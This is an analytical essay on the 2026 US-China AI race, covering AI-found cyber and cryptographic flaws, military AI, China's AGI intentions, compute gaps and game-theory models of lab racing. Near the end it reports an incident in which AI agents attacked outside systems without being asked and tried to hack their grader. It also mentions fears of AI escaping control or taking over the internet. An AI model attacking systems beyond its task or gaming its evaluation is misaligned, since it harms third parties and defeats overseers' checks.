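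Using the model for defence reduces its value for attack, because a flaw is useful to a spy only until somebody fixes it. When Mozilla repaired Firefox, it removed flaws that Chinese hackers or the NSA could have used. The Next Web reports that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, has said the defects are "finite" and defenders can find them all. If he is right, a lead in this field loses some of its military value as defenders fix flaws, at least in software that somebody maintains. A water company with 20-year-old control equipment and no security staff would stay exposed for much longer.

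Several warnings go further than this evidence. In June 2026, intelligence partners from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said there were months to prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. More than 100 companies gave a similar warning in an open letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). These are forecasts, and some of the companies sell products to counter the threat. Chinese hackers had also broken into American communications and infrastructure networks well before Mythos existed, so a country can do serious damage without the best model.

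### Codes and the request to stop

Breaking codes could bring a larger advantage than finding bugs. Allied codebreakers in the Second World War read German orders for years while the German navy kept trusting its cipher machines. In 2026 AI models contributed to three separate sets of findings about cryptography, which the public often confused with one another.

| Finding | What it weakens | Practical effect so far |
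|---|---|---|
| HAWK and AES, July | A new signature scheme, and a simplified version of a standard cipher | None on systems in use |
| Lattices, November 30 | The mathematics behind two standards meant to resist quantum computers | None, since older attacks are cheaper |
| Unpublished, acknowledged December 5 | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet today | No immediate threat, according to the companies |

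Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers made the July findings with Mythos Preview. The lattice results caused more alarm because governments are moving their secrets to systems based on lattices, a type of mathematical grid. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, explains that these results didn't break anything because the new attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Against the current American standards, the attack also takes vastly more computation than attacks that cryptographers already knew.

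The attack changes how fast the number of steps grows as the problem gets bigger. In an invented example, an old attack takes 2^(0.3*n*) steps on a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³). At *n* = 1,024 the old attack takes about 2^307 steps and the new one takes 2^1000. At *n* = 8,192 the new attack takes fewer steps, 2^2197 against about 2^2458, but both are far beyond any computer. Somebody may improve the method until it works at practical sizes, and CIRG expects improvements soon. Other results in the same release strengthened the case for a different kind of lattice system, so Anthropic may have helped defenders as much as attackers.

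The unpublished findings worried officials more. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration then asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether they all did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

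The New York Times also reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, and wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Both accounts rely on unnamed people, and the NSA pushed back against them on December 8 (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). On December 2, the agency had publicly urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, though it and two other government offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

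Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI responded in a joint statement on December 5, confirming that they had separately found weaknesses, reported them to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a request to pause but argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, interprets this as resistance to limits on American labs.

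If the reports are right, strategic competition led officials to ask for less research, so rivalry with China does not always make the government want more AI sooner. A way to break a rival's codes is valuable only while it is secret, and private companies that guard their own premises may not be able to keep it secret. The companies drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry, pointing out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

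The request covered one field of mathematics and did not stop anyone from training a larger model. But VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he likens to a secret regulatory regime. Protecting the public may not be the only reason, since the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and a small team under its supervision would suit an agency that wanted a new method for itself.

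### Analysts, planners and drones

Armed forces have used AI for intelligence and targeting for years, though mostly with older and simpler models than those the labs are racing to build. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which had practised with software from Project Maven in a long series of exercises. About 20 people could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps achieved this largely with image recognition, shared data and repeated practice, and a better chatbot would not have produced the same saving.

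AI's value for military planning is less proven. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, software proposed ten courses of action in about ten seconds, while human planners took around 16 minutes to produce three. A general who described the results said not all of the software's plans were viable. If staff must check all ten plans, the software may save them much less time than the difference between ten seconds and 16 minutes.

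Autonomous weapons have the clearest battlefield record, in Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight could raise its chance of hitting the target from 10–20% to around 70–80%, partly because jamming no longer stops the drone. This software has to run on a cheap chip inside the drone, whereas frontier models run in data centres. Amodei's drones would probably need small, reliable models and factories that can build millions of airframes, which a leading AI lab may not have.

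The claim that AI will speed up weapons research is almost entirely a forecast. Cryptography comes closest to a demonstration, because a mathematical result can itself be a weapon there, whereas a new missile design still has to be tested and manufactured. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in a decade, but no public result comes close to that.

### Whether the fastest adopter wins

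The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the most developed argument that countries gain more from using a technology widely than from inventing it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compares how countries gained from past industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to how widely American industry adopted new machine tools and ways of making interchangeable parts. This was possible because the country trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, even though its best scientists were often behind Europe's. His diffusion theory implies that the winner in AI will be the country that uses it in the most places, even if another country trains the best model.

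Ding's book is mainly about economic power, but he and Allan Dafoe had already applied the argument to armed forces in a paper on electricity, which changed war gradually and through many separate uses. In another case, Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the United States and Japan used it far more effectively. The theory rests on a few historical examples, though. AI might spread through an army much faster than these suggest because, unlike electricity, it could help with its own installation, for example by writing the software that connects it to the army's databases.

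The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls an American lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb new AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the outlet that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. He thinks the Pentagon's main difficulty is turning prototypes into systems that people trust. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 also declares that "speed wins", although The Cipher Brief says the budget did not reflect this.

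Slow military adoption cancels a lead in AI models only if the rival's forces adopt new models faster by at least the length of the lead. Suppose American models are six months ahead. If both countries' forces take three years to turn a new model into a working system, the American forces get theirs six months earlier. If China's forces need only two and a half years, both get theirs at the same time, and if they need two, China's forces are six months ahead. The Cipher Brief argues that China has the advantage in adoption speed because it can put its technology companies to work for its military at once, while the United States would first have to pass a law.

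In cyber operations, the delay is much shorter. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos within weeks of its announcement, because an agency that already has hackers and computers needs little else to use it. A small lead is therefore most useful there, but competitors can catch up quickly. OpenAI said on September 1 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That was less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. OpenAI set the threshold itself, and reaching it doesn't prove that Astra matched Mythos, but the short gap suggests that no American lab can count on a long lead.

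### How rivals might react

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, treats a decisive military lead as one of five possibilities. AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to retaliate. It might shift power gradually, through productivity and better-run armed forces. It might also help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, or act on its own against its makers' wishes. The pursuit of AGI could also make war more likely, whether or not anyone succeeds. Mitre and Predd note that new technology has rarely produced a wonder weapon, with nuclear weapons the main exception. They add that an institution's capacity to adopt a breakthrough has usually mattered more than making it first. They still advise the government to prepare for all five possibilities, because nobody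 can rule any of them out.

Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage especially hard to achieve. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every enemy submarine and mobile launcher at the same time, and one mistake could lead to the destruction of several of its own cities. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that even very capable AI would struggle to do this. The defender can also respond with decoys, jamming and more missiles.

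*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) makes the opposite assumption, that superintelligence could be decisive, and considers how a country that was falling behind would respond. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They advise against a Manhattan Project for AGI because China would notice it and might attack it. Wang's newspaper advertisement about winning the "AI War" had appeared two months earlier.

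Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in a standoff they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would first spy on the project. It could then use cyberattacks to corrupt the training runs or damage the power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every state expects this response, none gains by making a bid for dominance. The three want governments to state in advance what would provoke such an attack, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. The rest of their strategy is to keep dangerous AI and chips away from terrorists and to make more chips and drones at home.

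Critics doubt that the threat would work. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that rivals could not tell reliably how close a project was to superintelligence, so they might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one that relied on better algorithms rather than a larger facility. The forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed out that sabotage may delay a project by only a few months, especially if the developer has spread its work over many sites. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak, because a nuclear power promises to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, while a saboteur must act on a guess about the future. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence can work without perfect information and that the alternatives look worse.

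Whether Beijing attacks can depend heavily on that guess. Suppose it counts American domination as a loss of 100 and American retaliation for sabotage as a loss of 10, and expects sabotage to work half the time. Sabotage then looks worthwhile if Beijing thinks the American project has more than a 20% chance of ending in domination (0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10), so it might attack even if the true chance were 1%. American officials and executives who talk about decisive advantage may raise Beijing's estimate. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan before the advantage became durable.

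### Who believes in the military value

The belief that a lead in AI brings military advantage is strongest in parts of the US government and at some of the labs. US intelligence agencies treated AI as a central driver of power in their March 2026 threat assessment, according to The Cipher Brief. Hegseth argues in his strategy that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh those of moving imperfectly. Bessent believes the American lead already has diplomatic value, and told reporters in May that China was willing to discuss AI "because we are in the lead". Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect much larger effects. Ding and Estes accept that AI matters in war but doubt that the country with the best model will benefit most.

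Officials have acted on the belief that a lead in AI models brings military advantage, without waiting for proof. The NSA began using Mythos before anyone knew whether the model could get into the hardest targets. It then reportedly asked for a pause over codes, although nobody had broken them.

The effect on the labs is less clear. Anthropic cites Mythos as another reason why the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead". It also kept the model off general sale, which cost it revenue but advertised how powerful the model was. However, Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which business customers also pay for. The company could therefore have built the same model, with the same military uses, without considering competition with China.

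## Whether China is racing to AGI

Americans who say that China is racing to AGI may mean that the Chinese state is trying to build it, that Chinese companies are, or only that Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones. Beijing has begun to mention AGI but has not made it a national target. Several Chinese companies have made AGI their goal. Their best models are months behind the best American ones, and China is much further behind in its supply of computing power.

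### What Beijing has written down

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017. The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and aimed to give China a "first-mover advantage", according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It set a goal of world leadership by 2030 and called for civilian and military researchers to share their results. The plan is clearly meant to increase national power, but High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found only one passing mention of AGI, in an item about mathematical models and theories.

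Eight years later, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set targets for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and foreign cooperation. The State Council also wanted breakthroughs in very large computing clusters and more use of AI in national security, but Transformer points out that the initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

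The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, mentions AGI. In Euclera's English translation, a sentence about AI agents and robots ends with "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A box on brain science also proposes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", which is a different line of research from the language models that American labs are scaling up. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which is true only if the research item from 2017 doesn't count. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in about 140 pages and suggests that the drafters didn't understand its importance, though they may have understood the idea and doubted it.

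Johanna Costigan, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), writes that the Chinese term for AGI translates as "general-purpose" AI and refers to the system's range of uses, whereas American definitions usually compare the system with a human mind. She adds that the Chinese government's work report for 2026 did not mention AGI, and infers that Beijing sees it as a longer-term goal.

The plan's language on chips is much stronger. The government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other technologies that China has trouble making. It promises only feasibility studies for very large AI computing clusters. If the government expected to need those clusters for AGI by 2028, it would probably have finished the studies already.

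### Adoption or strategic intent

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan similarly thinks Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products such as cars and robots, partly because policy steers them that way. The Wire China reported in September 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising step but probably not enough to reach it. Transformer also found no concerted government attempt to centralise the country's computing power, as a state-led AGI project would require.

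Anthropic reads China's intentions differently in *2028*. Chinese military strategists describe "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout the armed forces, as the way to catch up with the US military and eventually surpass it. Anthropic reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. The defence publisher Janes also lists the move to "intelligentised" warfare among the new five-year plan's military priorities. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. It launched its main chip programmes years before the American export controls, so the programmes can't have begun as a reaction to those controls.

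All this is good evidence that Beijing wants military AI and its own chips, but weak evidence that it wants AGI, because an army can run a drone swarm on small models and a country needs chips for phones, cars and missiles anyway. Still, the adoption-first reading can make China sound more relaxed than it is. Martin Chorzempa, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan, and quotes military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions". He finds the plan strikingly similar to Trump's AI Action Plan in treating AI as crucial to strategic competition.

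Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip is more informative than any of these documents. When Washington allowed the chip's sale to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, even though Chinese labs could have used the computing power immediately. A government that believed AGI was two years away and would decide the balance of power should have taken every chip it could get. Fear that Washington would cut off the supply again could also explain the limits, but it would have been a good reason to stock up first.

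*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, notes that neither the US nor China yet shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China could still have a secret AGI programme. It could hide a research team fairly easily, but a data centre large enough to train frontier models would be hard to hide from satellites.

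Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, does describe an "accelerating race" between the two countries to build the most powerful systems first. This is compatible with his view of the Party if Chinese companies are doing most of the racing.

### What the Chinese companies want

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a Chinese company pursuing AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's destination was AGI. He funds DeepSeek from his hedge fund, and he said the American ban on advanced chips was its problem and money never had been. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and would be only a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it profits when customers believe AGI is coming.

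Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, also say they aim to build AGI. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has described a route to AGI that ends with models improving themselves without human help. Aschenbrenner expects the American labs to take a similar route.

The Chinese companies that aim to build AGI have much smaller budgets than the largest US companies. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, and Moonshot raised about $500 million in a round at the end of 2025. Alibaba, which is far richer, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. This averages about $18 billion a year, a tenth of what Alphabet expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. Chan estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion that year.

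Chinese labs' low spending doesn't prove low ambition, because they can't legally buy the best chips and their investors have less money. Chan accepts that the labs' interest in efficiency comes partly from necessity. Lifting the US chip controls would show whether Alibaba and DeepSeek would build enormous training clusters or more consumer products such as shopping assistants, but the US government is unlikely to lift them.

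Some Chinese researchers also mean something different by AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will achieve it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, believe that AGI has to act in the physical world. On Zhu's view, China's push into humanoid robots may be a step towards AGI, though an American who expects AGI to come from a data centre would see it only as industrial policy. Beijing's city government backs Zhu's institute, so parts of the Chinese state do pay for AGI research.

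The state influences these companies mostly through prices. Charles Sun reports in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids, and that subsidies have reportedly halved the power costs of some data centres with Chinese chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips to qualify for public contracts. These incentives help Chinese chipmakers but push labs towards weaker hardware, which would be a strange policy if the state were trying to help those labs reach AGI first.

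Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the companies with China's most advanced models are civilian and have few or no links to the military. The PLA's use of DeepSeek doesn't necessarily contradict him, since anyone can download DeepSeek's open models. But a Chinese lab could hardly fight its country's defence ministry in court, as Anthropic did in the US, so its founder's civilian intentions are less reassuring than an American founder's would be.

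### How far behind they are

Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months. If an American model scores 60 on a test in March and a Chinese one reaches 60 in September, the gap is six months. Graylin puts the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. This is probably a little shorter than Anthropic's estimate of "several months".

Estimates of China's lag depend heavily on which models one compares. Chan writes that DeepSeek's V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, nearly matched both OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning. GPT-5 was then almost four months old, and Gemini 3 was two weeks old. The estimates also leave out models that American labs have built but not released. And even if the lag in months stays the same, the gap in capability can grow. If the best models gain two points a month on some test, a six-month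 lag means a gap of 12 points, but if they gain four points a month, the same lag means a gap of 24.

The newest Chinese models have kept the lag short. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. But it still trails the strongest American models, which are closed. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claims it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Alibaba did not release the weights, so outsiders can't run the model themselves.

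The gap in computing power is much wider. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

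| What is compared | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, May 2026 | China at least several months behind | Anthropic |
| Best models, 2026 | China two to three months behind | Graylin |
| Horinger and Colossus 2, November 2026 | Horinger has about 7% of the capacity | Epoch AI |
| Yearly chip output of Huawei and Nvidia | Huawei at 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 | Study cited by Anthropic |

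China is only months behind despite its shortage of chips, partly because its labs use more American hardware than these figures suggest. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover sales of chips but not remote access to them. It also cites a criminal case in which prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

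Chinese labs have also learned to do more with each chip. One technique, quantization, stores the numbers inside a model less precisely. Cutting them from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the model needs, often with little loss in performance. Moonshot has built quantization into training, using 4-bit numbers.

Chinese labs also copy American models by training on their answers, a practice called distillation. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of their success, because their technical reports contain real innovations that American AI leaders have acknowledged. A lab that trains on Claude's answers can get close to Claude but will struggle to get ahead that way, and it can't copy a model that Anthropic keeps to itself. So the more China's position depends on distillation, the less likely China is to reach AGI first. Anthropic's partial answer is that Chinese labs also use American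 models as tools for their own AI research, and a good enough model might help them overtake the American labs.

The effect of export controls is harder to judge. Graylin observes that the gap narrowed while Washington was tightening them. Anthropic replies, in effect, that without the controls China would have caught up or gone ahead. Nobody can test that claim directly, but executives at top Chinese labs name the shortage of chips as a chief constraint. Their statements are some evidence for Anthropic's view, since Chinese officials prefer to call the controls futile. But the shortage is also a convenient excuse for a lab that has fallen behind.

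Computing power would still matter after a Chinese lab had caught up, because the decisive advantage Aschenbrenner describes comes from running vast numbers of AI researchers at once. If both countries had the same model but America had 25 times the computing power, China could run 40,000 AI researchers for every million in America. For anyone who fears a Chinese AGI, this is a better reason for calm than the cautious wording of a five-year plan.

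### Acting on a mistaken belief

If Amodei fears a Chinese sprint to AGI, that fear can be a real motive even if no sprint is happening. He could also accept everything Sheehan and Chan say about Beijing's present aims and still worry, because a government can change its aims in a month and the labs and engineers it would need already exist. In that case, China's capabilities matter more than its written plans.

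But someone who reasons this way should pay close attention to how far China lags and to its access to chips. If good evidence showed that China was two years behind and a lab kept building at the same pace, fear of China would not be setting that pace.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and his co-authors warn that the belief that China is racing may also make itself true, although China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". American officials say they intend to dominate AI and cut off China's chips. Chinese officials conclude that the United States wants to hold their country back and spend more on chips and large models. American companies then cite that spending as proof that they were right to hurry. The paper adds that the US government hasn't raced consistently either, since it let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China.

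There is some sign that US export controls have already made AI a higher priority for Beijing. Triolo, writing in the DigiChina forum, contrasts the new five-year plan with the last one, which the government drafted before the 2022 controls. The old plan treated AI and chips as ordinary industrial modernisation. The new one is much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks and securing the "strategic initiative". But ChatGPT also appeared between the two plans, and would have made AI a higher priority even without the controls.

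Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference around the time Trump published his AI Action Plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting complained about the plan's opening line, on a race for "global dominance", saying it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes how a US slogan could weaken the Chinese officials and scientists most inclined to go slowly.

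Whether restraint would benefit the United States depends on how much it would lower the chance that China races. Under the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used to argue against racing, it would have to lower that chance by more than a third. Beijing already wanted to lead the world in AI in 2017, before most American politicians had thought about the subject, so American restraint would not have removed the rivalry, though it might have kept AGI out of it. The evidence from Chinese documents suggests that AGI is the part of the American programme that Beijing has been slowest to adopt.

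### What the two governments have discussed

Official talks might correct mistaken beliefs on either side, but until 2026 the two governments had held only one meeting devoted to AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* says the meeting focused on military uses and had no follow-up before the May 2026 summit. Some people in China wanted more. The newsletter AI Safety in China notes that Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, called in February 2026 for cooperation on catastrophic risks.

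Trade dominated the summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing in mid-May, but their governments agreed afterwards to set up a dialogue on AI. According to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026), when reporters asked Trump which guardrails he had discussed, he mentioned "guardrails that we talk about all the time". He answered "Could be, yeah" when asked whether the risks included biological, nuclear or cyber ones.

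China's commerce ministry confirmed that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Curi and Caputo (2026) had reported beforehand, in *Scoop*, that the United States was open to discussing shared risks. Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026), but the ministry's account of what the two sides agreed is almost entirely about tariffs and investment.

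Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent announced a new round of AI dialogue in November. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two governments were building direct channels to warn each other about serious AI incidents. These channels are the most concrete result so far. Neither government has announced a limit on training, a shared safety test or a way to inspect the other's data centres.

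Sheehan expects little more for now but thinks the talks are still worth having. He argues that binding agreements are probably out of reach, but that each side can learn whether the other understands a risk and has seriously tested for it. Without that information, leaders in both countries will assume that the other side is sacrificing safety to win. He also warns against letting China exchange promises on safety for access to American chips. Holding the dialogue inside trade negotiations, under a treasury secretary and a commerce ministry, makes that bargain more tempting.

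A warning channel might stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it would not give either government the information it needs to safely conclude that nobody is about to win the race. Washington would need to know how close DeepSeek is to AGI, and Beijing would need to know what OpenAI has built but not released.

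## Whether the companies would slow down without China

If an American lab slows down, another American lab is the most likely to overtake it. Game theory suggests that this rivalry alone is enough to keep the labs racing. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several labs publicly supported slowing down and the president refused, which was close to a test of this idea.

### How a race erodes safety

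*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates OpenAI, offers a simple model of the problem in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

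Two numbers describe the race. The first is μ. If it is large, skill mostly decides the winner, and if it is small, a team can win by cutting corners. The second is enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so it doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, but it also runs slightly more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Two bitter enemies with μ = 1 therefore each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%, rising to 80% with five such teams.

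The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous here. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge of where each team stands. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

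Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the pattern that more teams make the race more dangerous. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. With the importance of skill set at μ = 5 and enmity between teams at half its maximum, the risk of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five.

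If five American labs and one Chinese lab were all bitter enemies who knew nothing about anyone's skill, the chance of disaster at μ = 1 would be 83%. Removing the Chinese lab would lower it to 80%, and then halving the enmity among the remaining five would lower it to 60%. Nobody has measured μ or *e* for the real labs, and the model gives every pair of teams the same enmity. If the American labs feared losing to China much more than losing to each other, removing China would help more than these figures suggest. But the founders' emails and lawsuits suggest that they fear losing to each other quite a lot.

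### Two labs and a foreign rival

An invented example separates the two rivalries. Two American labs each choose to go fast or slow. Being first is worth 10, and a tie is worth 5 to each. Each lab that goes fast lowers both labs' payoffs by 2 because of expected harm, such as from an accident that damages the whole industry. The first number in each cell is lab A's payoff.

| | Lab B slow | Lab B fast |
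|---|---|---|
| Lab A slow | 5, 5 | −2, 8 |
| Lab A fast | 8, −2 | 1, 1 |

Whatever lab B does, lab A gains 3 by going fast (8 instead of 5 if B goes slow, or 1 instead of −2 if B goes fast). Lab B is in the same position, so both go fast and get 1 each, although they would get 5 each if both went slow. There is no foreign rival in the example so far. The labs need someone to enforce an agreement, and any penalty above 3 for going fast would be enough.

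Suppose a foreign lab overtakes both firms with probability *p* if they both slow down, at a loss of 10 to each. An enforced agreement is then worth 5 − 10*p* to each firm. At *p* = 0.1 it is worth 4, compared with 1 from racing. If *p* is above 0.4, the agreement is worth less than racing, and the firms would turn it down. In this example, rivalry between the firms starts the race, but the risk of being overtaken by a foreign lab can keep them from agreeing to end it.

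The threshold of 0.4 depends on how dangerous speed is and whether the foreign lab might win anyway, both of which are often disputed in this debate. If each fast lab adds 3 in expected harm instead of 2, racing is worth −1 and the threshold rises to 0.6. With no harm at all, racing is worth as much as both labs slowing down, so even a tiny foreign threat rules out an agreement. If the foreign lab would overtake with probability 0.2 even when both American labs went fast, racing would again be worth −1 and the threshold would be 0.6. The choice therefore depends on how much slowing down adds to China's chances, which is smaller than China's chances overall.

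### The call to pace the frontier

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. His main reason is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about summer 2026 because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He writes that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results if left unchecked.

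Outside evidence supports the speed-up, though the public can't check most of it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI helps with the research. Anthropic removed a majority of the most informative evidence from the published version, saying it could speed up other developers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a separate study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the skills relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

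Faster research makes slowing down both more useful and harder to agree on. Suppose self-improvement doubles the prize in the example, so that being first is worth 20 and a tie 10. Each lab would then gain 8 instead of 3 by going fast, and the penalty would have to be more than twice as large to deter them.

Amodei's other reason is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack these targets. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

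He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately and alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

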